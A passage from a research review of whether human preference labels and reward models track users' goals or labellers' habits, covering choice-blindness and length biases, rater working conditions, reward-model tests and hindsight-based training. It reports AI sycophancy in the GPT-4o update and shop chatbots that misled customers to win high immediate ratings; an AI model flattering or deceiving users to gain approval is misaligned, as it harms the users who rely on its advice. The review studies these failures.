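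*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt labellers' explanations of their choices. Fifty people recruited online picked the better of two answers and then justified their choice. On four trials each, the next page secretly showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One person picked a correct explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, after the swap, praised the other answer as specific and accurate, even though it called Lucifer a planet.

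People may choose carefully and then forget which text they chose, so this doesn't mean that 91% of preferences are meaningless. Some of those who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. But a sensible written justification is weak evidence that the labeller weighed those reasons when choosing.

### A habit would pass

A strong habit is stable too, so a habitual labeller may pass a repeat test more easily than one who is thinking about the user. The earlier example of a short, correct answer against a long, wrong one shows this. If a labeller picks the correct answer with probability $p$ each time and doesn't remember the first choice, the chance of making the same pick twice is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$:

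| Weight of habit, $w$ | Picks the correct answer | Makes the same pick twice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 91% |

The purely habitual labeller is the most consistent and almost always wrong. A company that kept only labellers who repeated at least 75% of their picks would keep this labeller and drop the one at $w = 0.25$, who is usually right. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to labels from inconsistent labellers, which would have a similar effect.

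They say that consistency isn't enough to establish a genuine preference. Their example is a labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the company meant something else. Habit can also produce consistent ratings that don't reflect a genuine preference, and clearer instructions may not fix that.

Inconsistency is therefore evidence against both a settled goal and a strong habit. The person who gave the same greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 was clearly not following a habit of scoring greetings highly. The exception is a labeller whose habit and goal favour opposite answers about equally strongly, as at $w = 0.4$, and whose choices look random as a result. So the published repeat tests suggest that many judgements are unstable, but provide little evidence about whether the stable ones come from goals or habits.

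### Features that labels favour

If labellers share a habit, they should consistently prefer answers with some recognisable feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier studies in which labellers tended to pick longer answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models trained on preferences often favour length, lists, jargon and flattery, possibly because labellers did.

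The size of these preferences varies widely between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers were on average only about three words longer than rejected ones and slightly more positive in tone. In PRISM, where Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, people still gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers and numbered lists, and lower scores to refusals. Length, numbered lists, refusals and a few other stylistic features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

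There is less evidence here about confidence. *compar:IA* warns that voters may favour answers that sound more confident or contain more emojis, and perhaps ones that arrive faster, but this warning is not a measured result.

Agreement has received the most attention. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three datasets of human comparisons and finds that preferred answers were only modestly more validating than rejected ones. This newest evidence weakens the usual view that labellers in general strongly prefer flattery, although optimisation can amplify even a small preference.

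Labels are safer evidence of these preferences than a trained reward model, which may favour long answers even if labellers did not. When Wu swapped half the labels at random, which left no information in them, the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

Even a clear preference in the labels has several possible explanations:

| Labels favour | Habit | Present goal | Guess about quality |
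| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Long answers have usually been the right pick | The labeller wants to finish quickly, and length is easy to see | A longer answer probably covers more |
| Lists | The labeller has picked hundreds of lists | The user needs to follow steps | An organised answer probably took more care |
| Confidence | Hedged answers have usually lost | The labeller wants a clear answer | A confident answer is probably right |
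| Agreement | Agreeing answers have usually won | The labeller enjoys agreement | The user is probably right |

An experimenter could separate these explanations by removing one reason at a time. If labellers pick confident answers because they guess those answers are right, they should stop when they see a verified solution next to both answers. If they pick agreeing answers because they enjoy agreement, the preference should shrink when the opinion in the request belongs to a stranger. A habit should survive both changes, at least for a while. The available datasets don't include either change.

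### Thumbs-up feedback and GPT-4o

In the best-known case of feedback going wrong, OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users rather than ratings from paid labellers. The company believed that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward, along with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

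A thumbs-up takes a second and requires no comparison, so it may often be habitual. But a user who clicks because praise feels good is pursuing a present goal, and one who clicks because the praise seems accurate is judging quality. OpenAI's account of the update doesn't separate these motives from habit. The update also changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and the company published no test of the clicks alone. The episode is fairly good evidence that quick approval can be a poor guide to what serves users, but it is hardly any evidence about habit.

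It also doesn't show that ordinary preference labels cause sycophancy. OpenAI said the main reward signal was counteracting it, but didn't say how much of that signal came from human comparisons.

### Conditions of the work

The people in these public datasets had little time to form labelling habits. PRISM participants rated about 45 answers each, and participants in the memory study judged about ten pairs each. Professional raters make far more judgments. The Nation (2025) reports an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers through seven to ten contractors.

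*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post, quotes the Guardian's interviews with some of these workers. One rater at the contractor GlobalLogic was first given 30 minutes per task, and later 15, to read, check and rate answers of around 500 words each. In 2023, raters of Google's earlier chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

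Reading two such answers takes about four minutes at an ordinary speed, but 15 minutes may not be enough to check their facts as well. This gives raters a reason to rely on signs of quality that are visible at a glance. At 15 minutes per task, a rater would complete 32 tasks in an eight-hour shift and pass 4,000 in about six months. People practised for 4,000 trials in the four-day key-pressing experiment, though habits should form more slowly with varied answers than with four symbols.

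High daily volumes also favour habits, because raters benefit from whatever lets them finish sooner and have less time to reconsider a familiar choice. A fixed quota would do the same. But workers' accounts don't show how anyone chose between two answers. A rater can take a shortcut deliberately to beat the timer and might stop once the timer allows more time, whereas a rater whose shortcut has become a habit would keep using it. To tell the two apart, companies would need to change the time allowance at random, as the movie experiment did, and keep records of each rater's experience.

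### Labellers under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions also affect labels through the labeller's state of mind. They hypothesise that labellers strained by long periods of reading about abuse, self-harm or violence may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally over answers that move on to advice or professional help. The strain might come from other work, such as content moderation, or from comparing answers to distressing requests.

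The paper illustrates the possible effect with assumed numbers. Suppose labellers would normally split evenly between two answers, but strained labellers, who produce a fifth of the labels, are 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting one. The comforting answer then wins 53% of the time, and its learned reward is 0.12 higher than the other answer's. Labellers who share an employer and a schedule may also make the same errors. If they work in groups of 200 and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 labellers provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes the average bias harder to measure but doesn't increase it.

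None of this has direct support yet. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little comes from work that compares answers. They predict that labellers' preference for unconditional comfort grows with exposure to distressing material, but testing this would require companies' private records. Their other four predictions are about chatbots, for example that affected models will offer more comfort on distressing topics but not on neutral ones. They acknowledge that a company could produce the same pattern by designing its chatbot to be warm.

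Strain and habit would both bias labels in a consistent direction, but rest should affect them differently. If labellers prefer comforting answers because they are exhausted, that preference should weaken after a few days off or a period of neutral work, whereas a habit of picking those answers should persist. A company could test this by randomly assigning closely matched pairs to labellers before and after a break, without giving feedback in between.

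## Whether reward models change their scores when the goal changes

Labellers' habits affect users only if the reward model learns them. The devaluation test for a reward model keeps the two answers the same and changes the user's goal.

### Changing the request but not the answers

In some ways a reward model is easier to test than a person. Developers normally stop training it before they use it, so it can't learn from the test, and researchers can have it score the same two answers under hundreds of different requests.

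The ranking depends on the gap between the two scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bulleted router instructions score 3.0 and the plain paragraphs 1.5 for a user who is reading. When the user mentions that a phone will read the answer aloud, both scores fall by about half, to 1.6 and 0.7, but the bullets still lead by 0.9. The average of the two gaps, 1.2, is the part of the preference for bullets that is the same for both users. Half the difference between the gaps, 0.3, is the part that depends on the user's situation. The ranking reverses only if the part that depends on the situation is larger than the part that stays the same.

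### Four answers and four requests

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) come close to running this test. They built 1,097 items from existing questions about writing, mathematics, code, safety and general topics. For each question, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and organisation. Another language model read all four answers and wrote four new requests, each describing a situation meant to suit only one of the answers. It had instructions not to name the style directly. Each request has two paraphrases.

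One item asks what armed robbery is:

| The user | The intended answer |
| --- | --- |
| Is preparing legal documents and needs a precise, objective definition | Two formal sentences |
| Has to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop | A long, chatty explanation with a bank robbery as an example |
| Has never heard of it and wants the basics without jargon | A short, informal explanation |
| Wants a detailed legal analysis | A long, formal explanation of the elements of the crime |

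The reward model scores all four answers for each request. It should score the two formal sentences highest for the legal documents and the chatty explanation highest for the workshop.

A reward model that ignored the request would rank the answers the same way every time. Its top answer would be the best one for exactly one of the four requests, so it would pick the best answer 25% of the time. It would also get half of the pairs right, because each pair comes up twice, once with each answer as the better one. A fixed preference for long answers, however strong, therefore wouldn't raise its score on this test.

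Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, including general chatbots that they asked to act as judges. The last column shows how often a model ranked all four answers identically for a request and both of its paraphrases:

| | Pairs right | Best of four | Same ranking after rewording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any model that ignores the request | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
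| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |

The best models do much better than a model that ignores the request would, so their scores depend on what the user wants. But even they pick the wrong answer about half the time. RM-Mistral-7B got 50.0% of pairs right and picked the best answer 25.2% of the time, as expected if it ignored the request or scored at random.

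The drop from 70% on pairs to 49% on the best of four is mostly due to having more answers to choose from, though Zhou and Li present it as a further weakness. If the right answer has a fixed advantage and each score also contains independent, normally distributed noise, a model that gets 70% of pairs right will pick the best of four about 47% of the time.

The last column is more worrying because even the Skywork model changed its ranking in 42% of cases when only the wording of the request changed. Some of the changes in its ranking when the user's goal changes are therefore probably also responses to wording. But a swap between the third and fourth answers counts as a change, so the top choice is probably more stable than these figures suggest.

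A good score wouldn't prove that a reward model represents what an answer does for the user, either. The model could get one by rating formal answers highly after formal requests and chatty answers highly after chatty ones, much like the labeller who habitually picks bullets whenever a request contains "how do I".

### Adding a rule or removing the question

A single added sentence can change a reward model's scores. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) paired each of 200 maths problems with a "math book" that included the solution. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong response, a correct one that admitted using the solutions, and a correct one that didn't mention them. A reward model scored all three with and without the instruction "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."

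Without the instruction, both correct responses scored highly. With it, the response that admitted using the solutions lost much of its advantage, although correct responses still tended to score higher than wrong ones. Ferreira and colleagues plot the scores without giving averages, so the size of the shift is unclear. Still, the same responses scored differently depending on what the user had asked for, which is direct evidence against a completely fixed preference, at least in this reward model.

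However, the rule was easy to apply because it named what the penalised responses mentioned. A user who says that a phone will read the answer aloud doesn't mention bullets, so the reward model would need some representation of how bullets sound. Also, the reward model could only detect whether a response admitted to using the solutions, not whether it had used them.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) made a more drastic change by deleting the question. They also swapped in another problem's question and replaced the original question's numbers with random ones. Their reward models had learned to predict whether a maths solution is correct, not which answer people prefer, so labellers' habits can't explain the results.

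The table shows average accuracy on four sets of maths problems when each reward model picked the best of several solutions:

| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No selection | With the question | Question deleted | Another question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork, 7B | 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama, scoring whole solutions | 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
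| Llama, scoring each step | 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Deleting the question did surprisingly little harm to the reward models' performance, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, rather than whether it solves the problem. But a maths solution usually repeats the numbers and states what it is trying to find, so a reader could often check it without seeing the question. All the solutions were also attempts at the same problem, so including the question wouldn't have favoured one goal over another.

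The results with another problem's question are also weaker evidence against the reward models than they seem. None of the solutions answers the new question, so a reward model that depended properly on the question would have no good basis for choosing among them. The Llama models did about as well as no selection, which is roughly how such a reward model should perform. The smaller Skywork model kept about half of its improvement (1.0 of 2.1 points), which is better evidence that its scores depend only partly on the question, although differences this small could be due to chance.

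Altering the numbers changed the scores most, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Xu and colleagues show the distribution of absolute changes, again without averages. We can't tell from this whether the ranking changed, because the scores of all the solutions to a problem might have fallen by the same amount.

### Topic, meaning and style

A reward model might respond to the topic of a request without responding to the user's goal. To study this, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, kept each request the same and made three versions of a good answer: a longer one, a shorter one with the same content, and a long one that drifted slightly off topic. On everyday requests for help, an ordinary reward model preferred the shorter version to the longer one only 24.6% of the time. It preferred the long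 on-topic version to the off-topic one exactly 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

They then trained a reward model to take more account of the request. First they trained a separate network to reconstruct a numerical representation of the request from the answer alone. Its error, $s$, is large when the answer reflects the request poorly. If a labeller preferred answer A to answer B, the penalty in training the reward model was

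$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-[(r_A-r_B)+k(s_A-s_B)]}}$$

where $r$ is the score and $k$ sets the strength of the correction. If A reflects the request better than B does, $k(s_A-s_B)$ is negative, so the reward model has to put A further ahead to fit the label. In effect, this adds a bonus for answers that stay on topic.

The new reward model chose the shorter version 48.0% of the time, close to indifference, and the on-topic version 64.2% of the time. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. Lu and colleagues explain that refusing a harmful request can look off topic, so they turned off the correction for the most extreme pairs.

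The user's goal never changes in this test. Both versions of the router instructions are on topic, so the network could probably reconstruct the request equally well from either. The reconstruction error is also almost no help in predicting people's choices, since the preferred answer had the lower error in only 49% of pairs. The method may reduce the effect of any habit labellers had of picking long answers, but it can't show whether they had one.

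*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to the user's goal. It uses 2,830 questions from individual users, each with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's wishes on a five-point scale, giving about 4.9 to those that covered the points and about 1.5 to those that avoided them. They also rated both kinds highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, although the answers that avoided the points scored somewhat lower.

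In the main test, reward models saw the question and the answers but nothing about the user. The best result was 75.9%, from Gemini-3-Flash on lifestyle questions. This test doesn't measure whether a model responds to a change of goal, because the models weren't given the user's goal. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to the overlap between what individual users want and what most people want.

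In a separate, more informative check, Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose from 72–76% to 98–99% when it was given the user's list. A capable judge can evidently use a goal that is stated explicitly. But Gemini had also written the answers from these lists, which may have made the answers easy to match to them. The right answer was also the same with and without the list, so the judge never had to reverse a preference.

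Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models relied on style. They had a language model reword every answer while keeping its meaning, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 points. This suggests the models respond to content rather than particular wording, though rewording may leave an answer's length and structure largely unchanged.

Ma and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that style isn't enough to identify the intended answer. Their evidence is that simple classifiers using only style, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, identified it 61–65% of the time. But the six reward models got only 60–68% right in the rewording test, even before the rewording, so style could account for much of their success. The classifiers did have an advantage, because they were trained on this particular task. *RMGAP* handles this problem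 better, because each answer is right for one request and wrong for the other three.

### Other reasons for a fixed ranking

If a reward model still prefers bulleted answers when the user is listening, habitual labels could be the cause, or the model may have failed to extract the goal from the request. When Ma and colleagues gave general reward models a user's past questions, accuracy fell. It largely recovered when another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted. The list drew on the same history but was easier to use.

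The scoring method also matters. Qwen3-235B got 70% of pairs right in *RMGAP* when it ranked the four answers together but 58% when it scored them separately. Its training was the same in both cases, so labellers' habits can't explain the difference. Ties probably explain part of it, because they are common with whole-number scores and Zhou and Li count them as errors.

The training data may also have contained too few goals, for example if nearly all the requests came from people reading on a screen.

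Finally, the item may not have a clear best answer, as with the armed robbery item. In the intended answer for the legal documents, the crime typically involves aggravated assault or battery. A lawyer might well prefer the longer formal answer, which sets out the intent, the taking of property and the use of a weapon more carefully. The workshop organiser asks about consequences, but only the longer formal answer mentions prison sentences. Either of the two informal answers would suit somebody who wants the basics.

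Language models wrote these items and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random 20%. Some of the "errors" may therefore be reasonable choices. Testing people on the same items would show how much room for improvement there is above 70%.

### Controls from a design for AI agents

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose but have not run a devaluation experiment that would rule out more of these explanations. It is for agents, meaning AI systems that act over several steps and receive the results of their actions.

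Experimenters would train two identical copies of an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues, training one copy briefly and the other for much longer. They would then make one of the rewards worthless and test both copies without feedback. They would also check whether each copy could still identify which response earns which reward, much as researchers check that people know which coin has lost its value. Finally, they would disable the part of the network that links cues directly to responses.

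If the agent has a strong habit, it should keep responding for the worthless outcome only after long training. It should still pass the check on outcomes, and it should stop responding once the direct link is disabled. If its goal-directed control is weak, it should keep responding even after short training, do badly on the check, and continue without the direct link. Schulz and Scheuber rely most on disabling the link, because a language model's training text includes descriptions of habits, and the model might reproduce the expected behaviour from that text. This step works only if experimenters can separate the two parts of the network.

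They also suggest a "told copy", which is given a description of the training instead of being trained. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, the experiment can't show that the training had any effect that a description wouldn't have.

Training corrects a reward model when it predicts a label badly, but unlike an agent, the model never receives the outcomes its scores lead to. Experimenters therefore can't devalue an outcome for the model itself. They can only change what the user wants and include that change in the request.

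Several of the controls still apply. Experimenters could train two otherwise identical reward models, one on 5,000 labels and one on 500,000, to see whether more training makes the ranking harder to change. They could also check whether a model has detected the user's situation by asking how the user will receive the answer and comparing its scores for the replies "by listening" and "by reading".

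Researchers would also need to compare the effect of a new goal with that of a paraphrase. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable measure. It calculates how much a disturbance such as a typo lowers the reward model's probability for the preferred answer in each pair, then divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. By this measure, a typo should have little effect, but a goal that favours the other answer should have a large one.

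None of these controls would show whether the labellers were to blame. Experimenters would have to vary who produced the labels, for example by training two identical reward models on the same pairs, one with labels from practised labellers who keep picking bullets for listeners and the other with labels from new labellers who pick paragraphs. If both models pass the check on the user's situation but only the first still favours bullets for listeners, the difference must come from the labels. To attribute it to habit, the experimenters would also have to show that the practised labellers knew paragraphs are easier to follow by ear.

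## Attempts to make labels and reward models reflect goals

Researchers have tried several ways to make labels, or the rewards learned from them, better reflect people's goals. Few of these attempts deal with habits directly, so it's often unclear whether they would help when a labeller picks bulleted answers out of habit.

### Teaching people how to judge

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the delivery-van game in which people had seemed to compare regrets more than partial returns. To make the labels fit the assumption behind a learning algorithm, they tried to change how people turned the game's payoffs into choices, but not what people wanted. In each main experiment, they steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and left a third alone.

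The first experiment displayed the relevant number beside each clip. A real company couldn't do this, because it doesn't know the reward in advance. In the second experiment, people learned to work out either the score so far or the best final score still possible. The best final score ranks clips with the same starting point by regret. People practised on 12 pairs with feedback, then labelled 50 more without it. The third experiment gave the same training but collected the labels in a new game, with a spaceship and different payoffs. The fourth experiment only changed the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

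The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule, without and with the steering:

| What changed | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers on the screen | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Question only | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

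The effects of training and wording are hard to separate, because the trained groups also got a new question, such as which path had the highest score so far. Since a new question alone raised the match with partial return by 10 points, wording may account for part of the 22-point rise after training. Changing the wording isn't reliable either, since in a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, neither new question significantly moved choices towards the rule it was meant to encourage.

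The groups were also very small. The statistical tests compared hundreds of individual choices, but from only 9 or 10 people per group in the practical experiments, so the results are less certain than they appear in the tests. In the same-game training experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, which makes the groups harder to compare.

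Labels that better matched the intended preference model didn't always produce better rewards. In the original game, training people to use partial return led to worse learned driving than not training them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from partial returns. In the new game, the reward learned from the regret group's labels improved even though those labels matched regret no better than the control group's, but with ten people per group, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

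### A rule, a goal or a new habit

People trained on partial return could apply the rule to a game they had never seen, so they had learned more than which pictures to pick. But they may have followed the rule mainly because the experimenters told them to. When asked how often they agreed with it, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret. Their instructions had told them, when choosing a path, to ignore whether the van looked likely to score more later, which most people would care about. Their labels were goal-directed in that they were trying to follow instructions, but the labels probably moved further from their own idea of good driving.

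Twelve practice pairs and 50 labels are also too few to show the effect of months of such work. The new game changed the pictures as well as the payoffs, so nothing in it would have triggered an old response, and it was therefore not a devaluation test. A better test would keep the original map, announce that coins now cost money, and check whether people with long training still prefer clips in which the van collects coins.

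In the new game, people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and they rated themselves worse at calculating the measure they had been taught. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by quick intuition. This could make judging less tiring, but it could also build a habit, so people trained this way would need another test after the payoffs change.

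A company could easily ask labellers "Which answer would get this user's router working?" instead of "Which answer is better?", but they would still have to predict what the user will do.

### Judging after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, try to remove the need for evaluators to predict outcomes. When people rate a chatbot right after a conversation, their ratings depend on how they expect things to turn out, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. In hindsight simulation, a language model simulates the user's next actions and their outcome, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing that outcome. The chatbot's claims can still influence what the simulated user buys, but not whether the product works as promised.

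Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which of three products has it. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $2,000 when a suitable television is available for $1,500 scores 0.75.

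A large language model acted as both customer and judge and produced 10,000 comparisons for training. One chatbot trained on the model's immediate judgements reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customer's actual score was −0.71. Training on judgements made with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the actual score to 0.18. With a smaller and less accurate simulator, the actual score was still 0.12.

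Two hundred people then shopped with another pair of chatbots, each person using one of them:

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returning the product | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the more honest one. This is the best evidence for collecting ratings later.

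The human study is not evidence that hindsight improves human labels, because an AI judge supplied the training labels and people only tested the finished chatbots. Those chatbots also learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, although some of the simulated experiments used one. The shop also has unusually clear outcomes, such as whether a television has 8K resolution.

For advice with slower consequences, the simulation has to run for longer. Suppose each step's reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and later rewards shrink by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping the simulation after $N$ steps can change the difference between two options by at most

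$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. It covers only what the simulation leaves out, not mistakes in what the simulation shows.

The people who rated the first chatbot highly were probably not acting out of habit. It had misled them about the products, and they judged sensibly on false information. Hindsight might still help with habits, because it shows labellers the outcome every time. A labeller who sees a simulated listener lose track of the bulleted steps might start picking paragraphs, much as the rats cut back once the devalued sugar returned. But labellers could also skim the simulation, or get used to picking whichever answer ends with a happy user. To test whether hindsight helps, a company could show outcomes to a random half of its practised labellers, then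 change the goal and compare the two halves without showing outcomes to either.

### Treating a habitual pick as weaker evidence

A developer could also leave the labels alone and change what the reward model learns from them. People seem to do something similar when they interpret each other's behaviour. In one story from *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016), a man starting a new job hears that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. He does so anyway and traps a colleague inside. Of the 41 participants told that the doorknobs at his home turned counter-clockwise, 32 put the mistake down to habit, 8 called it an accident, and only 1 thought he wanted to trap his colleague.

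Other participants blamed him less when his knobs at home turned that way (48 versus 69 on a 100-point scale). In a separate experiment, people expected him to make the mistake more often if he acted immediately than if he hesitated.

However, Gershman and colleagues didn't ask what the man preferred, so they didn't directly measure whether people discount a habitual action as evidence of preference. Even when his knobs at home turned clockwise, only 5 of 41 participants thought he had trapped his colleague on purpose. Participants' explanations differed mostly in whether they attributed the action to habit or accident, probably because wanting to trap a new colleague is an unlikely goal. People may also overlook habit when nobody mentions it. In a story about a commuter, a shortcut opened on the route home, and 86% of participants expected the commuter to take it even after watching eight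 trips along the old route.

A reward learner could apply the same idea with explicit probabilities. Suppose it starts out undecided about whether a labeller thinks bullets or paragraphs are better for a user. A goal-directed pick favours the better layout 88% of the time, while a habitual pick favours bullets 95% of the time regardless. If $h$ is the chance that a pick is habitual, then

$$P(\text{picks bullets} \mid \text{bullets better}) = 0.88(1-h) + 0.95h$$

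$$P(\text{picks bullets} \mid \text{paragraphs better}) = 0.12(1-h) + 0.95h$$

The learner's confidence in the layout that the labeller picked would then be:

| Chance that a pick is habitual, $h$ | After a pick of bullets | After a pick of paragraphs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 70% |

The learner updates little when a labeller who habitually picks bullets does so again, but it still learns a lot when the same person picks paragraphs. Giving all of that labeller's picks less weight would lose the information in the paragraph picks.

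The share of picks made out of habit, $h$, is hard to estimate. If it is known to be 0.5, enough labels will show which format is better, because labellers will pick bullets 92% of the time if bullets are better and 54% if paragraphs are. But if $h$ is unknown, 92% could also mean that paragraphs are better and 96% of picks are habitual. The learner could estimate $h$ from how many similar pairs the labeller has judged or, better, from picks made before and after a known change of goal. If it overestimates $h$, it will discount a real preference for bullets.

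### Modelling temptation and routine

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* applies this kind of reasoning to temptation. In one example, a person eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, taking a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop. The detour makes sense for someone who prefers the cafe but expects to give in to temptation, whereas counting visits alone suggests a preference for donuts.

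The method represents temptation by dividing a reward that is $d$ steps away by $1+kd$, where $k$ measures impatience, so a nearby donut can briefly seem better than a more valuable meal further off. It gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. This suggests that people don't simply count visits, though it isn't clearly a majority. The method doesn't model habit, and would need to before anyone could use it on a labeller's routine.

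Cundy and Filan (2018) come closer in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by assuming that people choose among familiar routines as well as single actions. A taxi driver who knows the way to work, for example, might reach a nearby landmark by driving to work first. An algorithm that models the driver as planning every turn could infer that the driver likes the streets along the detour.

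In a simulation with about 6.7 million possible rewards, Cundy and Filan gave their method five trips by a driver with such routines. It assigned a probability of 0.55 to the true reward, while a method that ignored routines assigned less than 0.03. Their method had no advance information about which routines the driver had, except that they led to at most three places from a list of 16.

They also tested the idea on people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The method used only a player's first few clicks to guess which of two equally distant articles was the target. Adding routines for reaching popular articles raised its accuracy from 62% to 66%. The improvement is modest, but the test used real players whose goals were known.

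As a series of actions gets longer, considering every combination of routines that could explain it quickly becomes impractical. A single preference label would be much easier to handle but would give much less information about the routine behind it. A more basic problem is that the simulated driver chooses routines by their current value, so it would stop going to a destination that became worthless, unlike an overtrained rat. The method therefore models practised skills better than it models habits that persist after devaluation.

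*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning to act well. It proves that some methods can recover such a person's reward, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. The proofs assume that behaviour improves over time, which may be true of new labellers. But if a company changes its guidelines, an experienced labeller's habits could make their latest labels worse than their earlier ones.

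### Reflective equilibrium as a target

To correct a label, a developer needs some idea of what it should have been. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) propose aiming for what people would choose if they carefully considered all the information available at the time. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, and suggest that AI systems could help people reach it by explaining options, making predictions and pointing out common mistakes.

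One of their examples shows that behaviour can be a misleading guide to preferences. In New York, 47% of people summoned to court for minor offences failed to appear. A clearer form reduced this by 7 percentage points, so at least some of these people had missed court because the form confused them, not because they wanted to. A short note on how each answer would sound when a phone reads it aloud might help a labeller in a similar way.

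The paper presents a proposal without an experiment, and Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that reflective equilibrium is hard to measure. They suggest giving a small random sample of people new framings and persuasive arguments, which should not change the choices of those who have reached equilibrium. As with other consistency checks, people with a strong habit would also pass, so a test for labellers should include changes that ought to matter. For example, a labeller at equilibrium would keep their choice when given a persuasive argument for bullet points, but switch to paragraphs on learning that the user will hear the answer read aloud. The AI assistant should also be tested, since it could steer labellers towards the answers it tends to produce.

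One could object that deliberate judgements aren't necessarily truer than quick ones. People who reflect may just invent reasons, as some participants in Wu's experiment did when they defended answers they had rejected. Habits can also be based on sound experience. For example, an experienced labeller may rightly distrust a certain kind of reference on sight.

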